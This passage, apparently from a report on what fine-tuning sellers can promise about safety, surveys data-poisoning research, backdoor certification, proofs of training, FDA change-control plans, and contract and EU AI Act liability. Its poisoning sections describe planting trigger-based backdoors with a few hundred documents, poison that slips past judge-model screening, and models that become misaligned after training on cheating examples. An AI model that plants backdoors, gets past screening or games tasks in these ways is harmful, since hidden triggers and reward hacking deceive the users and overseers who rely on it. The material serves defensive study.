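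*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) suggests that this difference is unavoidable. They conjecture that if a task takes *n* clean examples to learn, no defence can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned examples in a file of N. The intuition is that if one example in *n* is poisoned, a typical sample of *n* will contain some poison. They proved the conjecture for several simple tasks. If it holds generally, and the hospital's task takes 200 notes to learn, a defence could tolerate about 100 poisoned notes in a file of 20,000. Voting would be close to the best possible defence, and sellers could improve on it mainly by using models that learn from fewer examples.

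### Why a vote does not certify a chatbot

These certificates cover one choice from a fixed list, but a chatbot makes a long series of choices, each depending on the ones before. Ghitu and Wicker (2026) explain in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* that a certificate for the tenth word assumes the first nine are fixed. If poisoned data could have changed the third word, that certificate is unsound.

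A changed answer may also be harmless, as when it begins "To clean the counter" instead of "You should clean the counter". Ghitu and Wicker therefore distinguish stability, which means that poison cannot change the text at all, from validity, which means that it cannot produce a particular harmful text.

Suppose the 100 models vote on the next piece of text in a dosing answer, with 70 for "5 mg", 25 for "2.5 mg" and 5 for "50 mg". An attacker could make "2.5 mg" win by switching 23 votes from "5 mg", but would have to switch 33 to make "50 mg" win. The answer is therefore stable against 22 poisoned examples and, if "50 mg" is the only answer the hospital fears, valid against 32.

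Ghitu and Wicker extended this to longer texts and produced the first certificates for generated language. They certified an AI agent's tool calls against changes to up to 0.5% of the training data. For models trained on preferences, they certified that eight tokens in a row, only a few words, would stay the same. In practical tests against backdoors, voting reduced the attackers' success rate from 40–48% to below 6%.

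The method takes a lot of computation, because many models have to vote on every piece of text. Each certificate also applies to a particular prompt, and a certificate of validity covers only harmful phrases that somebody has listed. The hospital would need a new certificate for every question its doctors asked, and it would have to list every way of writing a wrong dose. Even then, a stable answer could be wrong, because the clean notes might have produced the same mistake.

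### What differential privacy can promise

Differential privacy, which limits how much one record can change the distribution of trained models, avoids some of these problems. Its bound applies to the whole model, so it covers chatbots as well as yes-or-no classifiers. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) works out what this bound implies for poisoning.

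Their proof changes the clean file into the poisoned one a record at a time, so *k* poisoned records can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^(kε). Here ε is the privacy setting, not the error rate in Kearns and Li's theorem. At ε = 0.1, this limit is about 2.7 for 10 records and about 22,000 for 100.

If the procedure would return an unsafe model once in 1,000 runs on clean notes, ten poisoned notes could raise that rate to at most 2.7 in 1,000. With 100 poisoned notes, the bound on the probability is above 1, so it places no limit on the risk. The seller also has to know the rate on clean notes, which the privacy proof does not provide.

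A common, weaker form of differential privacy adds a small allowance to the bound at each step, and Ma and colleagues show that it protects less well against poisoning. However, their attacks on two simple private learners did less damage than the theory permits. Stronger attacks may exist, so a seller should not count on this difference.

Both kinds of guarantee make it harder to learn from rare cases. A model that ten false notes can hardly change will also learn little from ten accurate notes about a rare disease. With 100 voting models, 20 notes about a rare drug reach at most 20 models, and the other 80 may outvote those 20. By protecting itself from a small group of false notes, the hospital could keep the model from learning what its specialists know about unusual patients.

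### How little poison can be enough

Ordinary training has no such guarantee, and a very small share of poisoned data can affect it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models proportionally more text, as developers usually do. Some of the training documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

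The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 such documents, but not with 100. The largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training data. If the backdoor's success had depended on the share of poisoned data, the largest models should have been much harder to affect.

Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples still mattered most when they varied the ordinary data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Without the trigger, the models behaved normally. They found the same in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

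A hospital therefore cannot protect itself from this kind of attack just by collecting more notes. But the 250 documents produced gibberish, which is a simple behaviour, and more complicated behaviour may take more examples. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in early training survive the safety training that developers add later.

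Careless collection can have a large effect too. Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights on files of 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% (100 examples) were bad. To imitate careless collection, they mixed passages from books with one-sided answers about Joe Biden, which a model had written in the style of a Fox News presenter. They also trained several of OpenAI's models on this mixture, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o reached almost the highest possible bias score after five passes through the data.

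Across the three kinds of bad data, larger models generally picked up the bad behaviour more readily than smaller ones, though the Gemma 2 series seemed to show the opposite trend. A seller that measured how much bad data a small model tolerates therefore could not assume that a larger model it sells would tolerate as much. The experiment is also a harsher test than most careless data collection, because all the one-sided examples were about the same man and agreed with one another, whereas random typing errors would partly cancel out.

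### Corrupted preference labels

In RLHF, a dishonest rater could poison the data by marking the harmful answer as better whenever the prompt contains a trigger. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) cites 2023 work by Rando and Tramèr, who tried to create a backdoor that would unlock any harmful request. The backdoor failed when less than about 5% of the preference data was poisoned.

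That is a far larger share than Souly and colleagues needed, possibly because the labels reach the main model only through the reward model's scores. The 5% figure may therefore not apply to DPO, which has no reward model. Ghitu and Wicker, using their certificates, found DPO considerably less stable under poisoning than supervised fine-tuning.

Even tolerating 5% poisoned labels is not much protection if only a few people do the rating. If 20 doctors each compare the same number of answers, one dishonest doctor supplies 5% of the labels. A seller could limit each rater's share, or have several raters judge the same pair, without knowing anything about medicine.

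### When clean data make the poison stronger

Clarke and colleagues found cases where adding clean data strengthened the effect of poisoned data instead of diluting it. They instructed a copy of the model Qwen3-8B to answer in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second copy trained on them never answered in German.

The researchers then added 100,000 similar lists for other users, without the German instruction. The model trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael and never otherwise. Training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps produced no German, so extra training time was not the cause.

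Their explanation is that the poisoned examples always combine the task with the name. A model trained only on those examples has no reason to connect German with Michael instead of with number lists. The clean lists show that the task does not call for German, which leaves the name. They express this in a simple formula for how strongly the model learns the trait:

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c)).

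nₚ and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q is the similarity of the clean task to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the name, respectively. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is about 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same kind raises it to 76%. If the added data are unrelated (q = 0), L stays at 3%.

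The formula also implies that some minimum amount of poisoned data is necessary, and in the experiments Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones. The formula does not explain why one of the models learned German from a large enough number of poisoned lists alone.

The effect also occurred with harmful behaviour. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating at tasks, each paired with an instruction to cheat. Under that instruction, 6.7% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. When only 20% of the training data was cheating and the rest was honest work under a normal instruction, the figure rose to 15.7%. The models were small and the researchers made the poisoned data themselves, so it is unclear how often this would happen by accident.

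Testing a batch of data on its own can miss a trigger that appears only when the batch is combined with other data. Suppose the hospital buys 2,000 extra notes from another clinic, all with that clinic's letterhead. The seller could train a model on those notes alone, find nothing wrong and approve them. Once they were mixed with the hospital's own notes, the letterhead could become a trigger. The seller has to test the model trained on the full mixture and include the letterhead in some of the test questions.

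### In which unit could a seller write a tolerance?

The results from Souly and colleagues suggest stating the tolerance as a number of examples. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found a poison in *Phantom Transfer* for which the percentage matters instead. They instructed a model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism, and had it write short answers to everyday requests. They then removed anything that seemed to refer to the target. Models trained on the remaining answers still came to favour the target, even when they were from a different family than the model that wrote the answers.

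Screening hardly helped. A judge model given an exact description of the attack flagged less than 6% of the poisoned answers. After training on what was left, GPT-4.1 named the United Kingdom as its favourite in 56% of its answers, compared with 50% when the researchers had removed examples at random. Having another model reword every answer only reduced the rate to 44%.

Draganov and colleagues mixed poisoned and clean answers to find out how much poison was necessary. When 40% of the answers were poisoned, a file with 2,000 poisoned answers had as much effect as one with 4,000.

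The two findings may be compatible. Souly and colleagues tied the bad behaviour to a rare trigger that never appeared in the clean text, so training on that text would not have weakened the behaviour. A general liking for Catholicism shows up in ordinary answers, so every clean answer trains the model away from it. This explanation is a guess, since nobody has run an experiment that varies only the trigger, and Draganov and colleagues tested the mixtures on one model with one target.

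A seller that promised to tolerate 1% of bad examples would be allowing 200 in the hospital's 20,000 notes. In a hospital chain's two million notes, the same promise would allow 20,000, which is 80 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed. A fixed limit of 200 examples would be too loose for a clinic with 400 notes, since it would allow half of them to be bad. The seller could apply whichever limit is stricter, but that still would not cover the German experiment, in which the backdoor appeared when the share of poisoned examples fell from 100% to about 5% and their number stayed the same.

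A tolerance based on experiments therefore has to specify the base model, the size and make-up of the file, the training settings and the behaviour tested. Proven tolerances are simpler, because voting and differential privacy both give a number of records and cover every possible change to them. For a vote, the seller could truthfully write, "This answer would be the same if any 20 records had been added or removed."

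The customer still has to estimate how many records are bad, which was also the weak point of Ozisik and Thomas's robust algorithm. To be 95% confident that fewer than 20 of its 20,000 notes contained a wrong dose, the hospital would have to check about 2,800 at random and find no errors. Such a check might be possible for typing errors, but a pharmacist would see nothing wrong with answers like those Draganov and colleagues used.

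When contamination is deliberate, it may be more practical to count people than records. If a contractor prepared 5,000 of the notes, the hospital has to allow for 5,000 bad ones, far more than any of these certificates covers. But if the seller had a reliable record of who wrote each note, it could put each doctor's notes in a separate shard. One dishonest doctor would then control one vote, however many notes that doctor had written, and a 70 to 30 result among 100 doctors' models would withstand about 20 dishonest doctors. The models would probably disagree more often, because a children's doctor and a heart specialist see different patients, so fewer answers would win by such a wide margin.

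## Proving which procedure was run, and approving a procedure in advance

A seller can promise to screen the hospital's file, mix in safety examples, or hold back 1,000 questions for a test, but the hospital cannot watch the seller's machines do any of this. If the seller skipped the safety examples to save money, the hospital might not notice for months.

Let W be the weights of the model the seller delivers. Evidence about the process, such as attestation, supports W = A(M, D), meaning that the seller ran procedure A on base model M and file D. Evidence about the model supports g(W) ≤ 0, meaning that the model stays within the hospital's limit on harm. Neither claim implies the other, because a seller can run A faithfully on bad notes and produce a dangerous model, or cheat and produce a safe one by luck.

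Who needs proof of which procedure was run depends on who did the training. If the seller trains the model through a fine-tuning API, the hospital wants proof. If the hospital trains it with a toolkit, the seller would want proof that the hospital followed the instructions before vouching for the result. An outside auditor might want proof from either of them without reading patients' notes.

### Fixing the data first

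The methods start by pinning down the dataset. A cryptographic hash function H turns a file of any length into a short string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that give the same string. The hospital can therefore publish a commitment

c = H(D, r),

where r is a long random number that it keeps secret. If somebody later changes one dose from 5 mg to 50 mg, the file no longer matches c. The random number stops outsiders from guessing the contents of the file and checking their guess against c. The hospital can also hash each note separately and combine the hashes in a tree, which lets it reveal one note and prove that the note was in the file, while keeping the rest private.

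A commitment doesn't show that anybody trained a model on the notes. That takes one of three further methods.

### Rechecking a transcript

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a method in which the trainer gives a verifier a transcript of the training, containing the data, code, settings and a series of checkpoints. The verifier picks some segments between checkpoints, repeats the training for those segments, and compares the resulting weights with the recorded checkpoints. The weights never match exactly because of small differences between machines, so the check allows a tolerance.

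Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, so they add a cheaper test. A model remembers an example best just after training on it. The verifier can measure this for an example d as

average error on unseen text − error on d.

The value should jump at the first checkpoint after the model was trained on example d. If the trainer invented that checkpoint, there is no jump. Testing 1% of the examples this way adds about 1.3% to the compute needed for training.

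A dishonest trainer could also start from the weights it wants and make up data that would lead to them. To prevent this, the order of the examples depends on a hash of the data. Changing a single character reshuffles the examples, so the trainer can't tailor one to the point in training when it will be used.

Choi and colleagues tested these checks on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights. The checks caught transcripts that joined two separate runs, transcripts with artificial checkpoints, and runs that left out some of the declared data. Secretly added data were harder to catch, because the verifier has to repeat the right stretch of training. A modest amount of data added in a few places would go undetected, and Choi and colleagues say that their method cannot yet spot planted backdoors. This gap is serious because 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in the poisoning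 experiments.

The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the model writes the training text as it goes, so nobody can fix the data in advance. The verifier also sees everything, including the patients' notes, unless both sides agree on a secure cluster for the checks.

### Proofs that keep the data secret

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. *ZKBoost* (2026) applies the idea to XGBoost, a method that an AutoML service might well use on the hospital's spreadsheet. It sets three requirements:

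- An honest trainer can always produce a valid proof.
- Anyone who produces a valid proof must know a dataset that the stated training algorithm turns into that model.
- The proof reveals nothing about the dataset or the model beyond the commitments to them.

To build such a proof, the trainer rewrites the computation as equations between polynomials and commits to all the intermediate numbers. The verifier then checks the equations at random points. Two different polynomials of degree d agree on at most d of the p possible points, so a false equation passes a random check with probability at most d/p. Since p is a prime number with dozens of digits, the verifier can ignore that chance.

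The difficulty is the amount of computation. Each training step involves running the model forwards, working out how every weight should change, and changing the weights, and the proof has to cover all of it. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, compare their own system with four earlier ones:

| System | What it proves | Weights in the model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
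| zkPoT | Training of a simple yes-or-no classifier | 1,000 | 10 minutes, after an hour for the commitment |
| ZKAudit | One training step | 3.5 million | 5.5 minutes |
| Kaizen | One training step | 10.1 million | 15 minutes |
| Confidential-DPproof | Training with differential privacy | 41,000 | 100 hours |
| zkLLMPoT | One score of a finished model | 1.1–1.5 billion | 41–59 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | One score of a finished model | 13 billion | 131 seconds |

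If the hospital trained on its 20,000 notes three times in batches of 32, it would need 1,875 steps. At Kaizen's speed, proving them would take 19 days for a model with 10 million weights. A model with seven billion weights is about 700 times larger, so the proof would take 36 years if proving time grew in proportion to model size.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) presents a system designed for the hospital's case. The system proves that a model was trained from a public base model using a stated training program and a committed dataset. It is meant mainly for LoRA and similar methods, which change few weights, although every training step still has to run the full model.

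Such proofs could keep the hospital's notes private, but a seller may also object that it would have to disclose its method, which may be the trade secret it is selling. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the proofs do not hide the training process, because the verifier has to know which computation to check.

Proofs can also let an auditor learn facts about secret data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZKAudit, in which the trainer first proves that a committed model was trained on committed data. An auditor can then request any calculation on the model or the data and receive the result with a proof that it is correct. For example, an auditor could learn how many of the hospital's notes concern children without seeing any of the notes.

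### Proving a test result instead

Despite its name, Liang and colleagues' zkLLMPoT provides evidence about the finished model rather than proving how it was trained, which avoids the computation that proving training would require. The auditor chooses a scoring formula and an acceptable range, and the trainer commits to the finished weights. The auditor chooses the test texts only after these steps. The trainer then runs the model on the texts and proves the score without revealing the weights. The amount of computation doesn't depend on how long the training took.

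This order of events is useful for the safety tests described earlier, which are valid only if the candidate model is fixed before anyone runs it on the test questions. Normally the hospital would have to take the seller's word for that, but a commitment lets the hospital check. The auditor can also count the attempts, because it supplies new questions for each one.

Each reported time is for one text of 512 tokens and is the sum of separate measurements of the model's operations on made-up numbers. If every dosing question needed its own proof, 1,000 questions would take about 36 hours for the largest model. The proof also applies to a copy of the model with rounded weights. The formula scores the probabilities the model gives to a text somebody else has written, so it could measure the probability the model gives to "50 mg", but it couldn't replace a pharmacist reading the model's own answer.

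### Secure hardware

Secure hardware is the more practical choice for large models. A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that even the computer's owner cannot read or alter. When software starts there, the hardware measures it and signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The hospital can check the signature before it sends any notes.

For years these environments existed mostly on ordinary processors, which are too slow for training large models. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) works around this on older equipment. The secure processor keeps the random numbers, the model and the checking program, and sends the heavy calculations to an ordinary graphics processor. It then repeats a random sample of those calculations to catch cheating.

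Newer graphics processors have their own secure environments. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system in which the main processor and the graphics processors each supply a signed report, and the links between them are encrypted. The graphics processor releases its keys only after the reports pass verification.

The hospital then has to trust the chip makers instead of a mathematical proof. The signature covers the software at launch, not the data that arrives later, so the training program has to hash the file of notes and include the hash in its output. Otherwise the hospital will know which program ran but not which notes it used.

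### What a valid proof leaves open

Suppose a conversion error doubles every dose of a blood thinner in the hospital's file. The hospital commits to the file, the seller trains on it exactly as agreed, and the proof is valid. The assistant then recommends double doses. None of these methods would detect a problem, because the seller did what it promised. They would also miss the problem if training on a harmless file weakened the model's refusals.

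The proof does rule out some cheating by the seller, such as using a cheaper base model or leaving out the safety examples. It becomes much more valuable when the procedure includes a good test. A secure environment could hold the finished model and the pharmacists' 1,000 questions, run the test, and sign a statement that 7 answers were dangerous. The signed statement would be evidence about the model, and the hospital would not have to trust the seller's report. The result would still depend on the pharmacists' questions and on whoever judged the answers.

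The hospital also has the reverse problem, because a dishonest seller can plant a fault that no practical test will reveal. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this, and shows that in some cases a seller who controls the random numbers used in training can do it even while using the agreed algorithm and data.

### Approving future retraining of a medical device

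A proof that the seller followed a procedure would be more useful if somebody competent had already approved the procedure. US regulators do something like this for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer that changes a device significantly, for instance by retraining its model, normally has to apply for permission again. Under a law passed in December 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device, which lets the manufacturer make the changes in the plan without a new application.

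The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan have three parts, and the FDA's reissued guidance (2025) keeps them. The first part lists the intended changes, which should be few, specific and verifiable. The second, a modification protocol, explains how the manufacturer will make and test each change. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

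The protocol is the closest equivalent to an alignment procedure. It has four components:

- **Data management.** The manufacturer describes how it will collect new data, how experts will decide the correct answers, and how it will keep test data away from the people doing the training. The test data should generally come from several sites that did not supply training data.
- **Retraining.** The plan names the parts of the model that may change and what will trigger retraining, such as a certain amount of new data.
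- **Performance evaluation.** The manufacturer sets the measures, statistical tests and pass marks in advance. It compares each new version with both the original and the previous one.
- **Updates.** The plan covers how the manufacturer will release a new version, tell users about it, and monitor it in use.

If a version fails its evaluation, the manufacturer has to record the failure and not release the change. It may repeat the test if it can show that the failure was unrelated to the plan. An approved plan is binding, although the guidance is not. A manufacturer that departs from the plan can end up with a device that is illegal to sell and that the government can seize.

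In effect, the FDA approves A, M, the safety test and a description of the data that A may use before D is known. The resulting guarantee is conditional and backed by the safety test.

### One approved device

AutoEF, made by Caption Health, uses ultrasound clips to estimate a patient's ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. The software was already on the market when the company asked the FDA in September 2022 to approve a plan for changing it. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Caption Interpretation Automated Ejection Fraction Software* lists four kinds of change: training on more data, using additional ultrasound views, improving how the software runs the algorithm, and making it faster.

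The main pass mark limits the typical difference between the software's estimate and an expert's, calculated as

√(mean of (software − expert)²).

It has to be below 9.2 percentage points. In the original study of 186 patients from three US institutions, it was 7.21 (95% confidence interval 6.62 to 7.74). Every retrained version has to meet the same limit. Caption Health submitted no new performance tests with the plan, so the FDA approved future versions based on the old results and the rules for the new ones.

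Two of those rules stop the company from retraining until a version passes by luck. The plan requires a minimum share of new cases in each test set and limits how many times the company can use a test set for the same purpose.

The pass mark is an average, so it can hide large errors. If the software were wrong by 5 points for 90% of patients and by 18 points for the rest, the figure would be 7.4, well within the limit. The clinician provides part of the protection, because they can edit the estimate and must accept or reject it. The FDA approved the plan in February 2023 and added this type of device to its regulations in June 2026. The Federal Register order, *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026), also requires enough test cases from important groups of patients to estimate performance for each group.

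AutoEF shows that a regulator can approve retraining before the data exist. But Caption Health gathers the data without its customers, trains and tests the model, and plans to release a single version for the whole country. A fine-tuning seller with 100 hospitals would have 100 different models, each trained on a file that the seller didn't choose. The FDA's guidance allows local versions if the plan explains which local conditions require them. Each hospital would then have to follow the data management rules itself, with expert labels and a separate test set, and the seller would have to make sure that it did.

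The assistant's task is also much less well defined than AutoEF's. AutoEF produces a number that a cardiologist can compare with a standard measurement, while the assistant writes free text on any subject a doctor raises. "Learn whatever is in the customer's file" is hardly a change specific enough to verify in advance.

### A part for a car that nobody has designed yet

Makers of car parts are closer to the fine-tuning seller's position, since they often don't know where a customer will use their product. ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, lets them develop a "safety element out of context". A chip maker, for example, can design a chip without knowing which car it will go in or whether it will control brakes or steering.

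The supplier writes down its assumptions about the car. Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) separates assumptions of use, such as timing limits and safety mechanisms elsewhere in the vehicle, from assumptions about the environment, such as electrical limits. The supplier analyses the hazards under these assumptions and writes the carmaker a safety manual on how to install, configure and test the part.

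The integrator, usually the carmaker, then has to verify and fulfil all the assumptions of use, according to Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions*. Electronic Design's *Apply the ISO 26262 SEooC Model to Automotive Software* says the integrator also has to check that the part's specification matches what the vehicle needs, and that the part runs correctly on the target system and passes tests in its final setting.

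Suppliers make modest claims for such parts. Texas Instruments writes that one of its components "aids in achieving systematic integrity up to ASIL-B", the second lowest of the standard's four safety levels. The company doesn't promise that the car will be safe. A fine-tuning seller could truthfully use similar wording.

### A safety manual for training data

A fine-tuning seller could also write a safety manual with assumptions about the customer's file. For the hospital, it might include these:

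| Assumption | Can the hospital check it? |
|---|---|
| The training uses the approved base model and settings | Yes, and attestation can prove it |
| None of the test questions appears in the training file | Yes for exact copies, less reliably for reworded ones |
| Fewer than 20 of the 20,000 notes contain a wrong dose | Yes, if pharmacists check a large enough random sample |
| The notes represent the patients the assistant will be used for | Partly, by comparing ages, wards and drugs, but next year's patients may differ |
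| Nobody has added or altered notes to change the model | Only through records of who wrote and handled each note |
| Training on the notes will not weaken refusals or have other side effects | Not from the file |

The first three assumptions are worth writing down because they give the hospital specific jobs to do, and a seller could make its promise depend on them without being evasive. Writing down the fourth would at least warn the hospital to run a new test before opening the assistant to the children's ward.

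The last assumption matters most for general safety, and the hospital could check it only by training the model and testing it. The seller should make it a test with a pass mark, as in the FDA's plans, instead of asking the customer to confirm it. If the seller left it in the manual as an assumption, the seller could blame the customer for every bad result, because a harmful model would show that the file had broken the assumption.

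A carmaker has the advantage that the part stays the same after installation. Electronic Design describes tests to confirm that software behaves the same after integration as it did during the supplier's development. If a model behaved the same after fine-tuning, the procedure would be equivalent to A₀, which does nothing. The hospital's notes are the setting in which the model works, but they also change the model.

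Engineers also know fairly well which conditions can make a chip fail, and they can measure voltage or timing to check that it is within its limits. Nobody has a comparable list of hazards for training data. Before the experiments, few people would have thought to warn about numbered lists or outdated bird names.

The comparison works better for the training software than for the model. An RLHF toolkit should apply the same formulas to every customer's data. Its supplier can test this before selling the toolkit, state which processors and software versions it is designed for, and give customers tests to run after installation.

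## Who answers for the result under contracts and law

Suppose the hospital's AI assistant recommends 50 mg of a blood thinner when the right dose is 5 mg. A doctor follows the advice and the patient has a serious bleed. The contract between the hospital and the seller determines how they share the cost, but the law determines whom the patient can claim against, whatever the contract says.

### Four legal terms

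A warranty is a promise in a contract that something about the product is true. If it is false, the buyer can usually claim compensation without showing that the seller was careless. Warranties suit facts that somebody can check, such as "we trained on your file with the agreed settings" or "the model gave 7 dangerous answers to your pharmacists' 1,000 questions". A warranty can also carry a conditional guarantee, though the two sides may dispute whether the hospital's file met the condition.

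Probabilistic guarantees work badly as warranties. If the seller promises that its procedure returns an unsafe model at most 5% of the time, a hospital with an unsafe model cannot show that the seller broke the promise, because that model may be one of the permitted 5%. Proof would require results from many customers. If 12 out of 100 hospitals got unsafe models, bad luck would be an unlikely explanation, since a true rate of 5% would produce at least 12 unsafe models less than 1% of the time. But probably only the seller would see all 100 results.

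A disclaimer is a clause in which the seller declines to make a promise. Many legal systems add some basic promises to a sale by default, such as that the product is fit for its ordinary purpose. Sellers use disclaimers to remove them.

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses, typically when a third party sues them. A seller could honestly offer one for every dataset, even though it could not honestly guarantee safety for every dataset, because an indemnity only commits the seller to pay if the model does harm. If it expected one customer in 50 to face a $500,000 claim each year, the average cost would be $10,000 per customer, which it could add to the price. But customers with full cover have less reason to check their data.

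Liability for a defective product comes from the law rather than from a promise, so the seller cannot narrow it through careful wording. In the EU, a manufacturer has to compensate people injured by its defective product, even if it took every care.

### What the sellers' terms contain

Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up behind Tinker, promises the least. Under its *Service Terms of Use*, last updated in January 2026, the company accepts no responsibility or liability to the customer for the creation of fine-tuned models. That clause has no exception for cases where the company supplied the training data. Customers who bring their own data must ensure that the data are "appropriate and sufficient" for the purpose. The company provides its models "as is" and gives no warranty for models that customers evaluate through the service. Under its *Model Acceptable Use Policy*, customers who download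 the company's weights are also responsible for how they use them, including modified versions.

If somebody sues Thinking Machines over a customer's fine-tuning, the customer must indemnify the company, with no cap on the amount. The company caps its own liability at $100 or the last 12 months' fees, whichever is greater, except in cases such as gross negligence, fraud or a breach of the law. A hospital that had paid $2,000 in fees in the last 12 months and lost a $1 million case could normally recover at most $2,000 from the company, and it might also owe the company's legal costs.

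The hospital could not use Tinker on these terms, because they forbid customers to upload legally protected data, including health information. It would have to negotiate a separate enterprise agreement, which would override the standard terms wherever the two conflict.

The big cloud companies deal with physical harm more directly. Microsoft warns customers that it did not design its online services for uses in which a failure could kill or seriously injure someone. A customer that uses them this way anyway must build its application so that a failure does not make people unreasonably unsafe. The customer must also cover all of Microsoft's losses from any resulting claim, even if the claim is that Microsoft designed the service negligently.

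AWS, Amazon's cloud business, allows customers to use its AI services to support healthcare. But its terms of May 2026 state that the services are not medical devices and that customers should not rely on them alone for clinical decisions. The customer bears any liability that follows. The hospital could argue that it complies because a doctor reads the assistant's advice before anyone acts on it, but it would still be liable if the doctor missed the error.

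Sellers promise more about copyright. Google Cloud promises to cover infringement claims over both its own training data and the output of its models. Microsoft defends customers against claims over output if they meet several conditions, including having sufficient rights to any data they used to customise the model. AWS offers a similar defence, with no cap on damages, for a list of its services. AWS's defence does not apply if the customer fine-tuned the model and the infringement would not have happened without the fine-tuning.

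This exception offers a practical way to separate the base model M's behavior from the effects of the customer's data. A tester can give M and the tuned model the same prompt, several times each because the answers vary, and compare the results. A seller could offer a similar safety indemnity, covering dangerous answers that M would have given without fine-tuning. That would be an honest promise, but the hospital would still bear every loss that fine-tuning caused, including losses that occurred because harmless notes weakened the model's refusals.

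The seller can probably promise more easily that the output won't infringe copyright, because it chose most of the training text and can search the output for copied passages. The seller has no similar way to recognise a wrong dose in the output.

Microsoft also makes its copyright promise depend on a test. Its *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* says that customers must test their own applications for reproduced third-party content, deal with any significant problem, and keep a report to show Microsoft if a claim arises. A safety promise could depend on a test in the same way, with the pharmacists' dosing questions replacing the copyright tests.

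Some terms also restrict what customers can publish about a procedure. Thinking Machines forbids customers from using its service for benchmarking. AWS and Google Cloud allow benchmarking but require anyone who publishes results to include everything needed to repeat the test, which a hospital could hardly do if the test used patients' notes. The public therefore learns less than it could about how one procedure performs on many private datasets.

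Google Cloud gives one warranty about how its software works. It promises that, for a year after delivery, products it classes as Premium Software will do in all important respects what their documentation describes. If they don't, Google repairs them, replaces them or refunds the customer. The warranty lapses if the customer modifies the software. A fine-tuning seller could reasonably give the same warranty for its training code, but could not give it for the base model, because the customer is paying for the model to be modified.

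A free toolkit comes with even fewer promises. NVIDIA publishes NeMo RL under the Apache License 2.0, a standard open-source licence. The user gets the code "as is", has to judge whether it suits the purpose, and can claim damages only where the law requires it or the supplier has agreed in writing. Unlike Thinking Machines' customers, an ordinary user does not have to indemnify the supplier. The licence also allows a consultant who redistributes the toolkit to sell its own warranty, so the hospital could buy one from the consultant even though NVIDIA offers none.

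### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets out what companies must do before anyone is harmed. Most duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A hospital in the EU that built an assistant for its own doctors would normally be the provider, even if a seller had run the training.

The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include medical devices that need an outside assessment. Software that recommends doses usually needs one. A hospital that makes a device only for its own patients can avoid the assessment under certain conditions, and the assistant might then not count as high-risk. It probably would count as high-risk if the hospital offered it to other hospitals.

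Article 10 requires the training, validation and test data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The provider has to record where the data came from and how it prepared them, state its assumptions, and look for gaps and biases. The hospital, for instance, would have to notice that few of its notes concern children. But data could satisfy Article 10 and still weaken the model's refusals. The provider has to catch that under other articles, which require testing and an appropriate level of accuracy.

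Article 25 requires a company that supplies tools, services, components or processes for a high-risk system to sign a written agreement with the provider. The Act's preamble gives model training and retraining as examples of such services. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. A fine-tuning seller might have to disclose its settings, its test results and known weaknesses of the base model, but the article does not require it to guarantee the tuned model. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt unless the tool is itself a general-purpose model, so NVIDIA would not have to sign an agreement for NeMo RL.

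Article 25 also makes a customer the provider if it turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider then has to cooperate unless it clearly specified that its system should not be used that way. A seller might claim this exception by citing a clause like the one AWS has on clinical use, but AWS's own claim would be weakened because its clause also allows uses that support healthcare.

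None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act itself lists, such as screening job applicants, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

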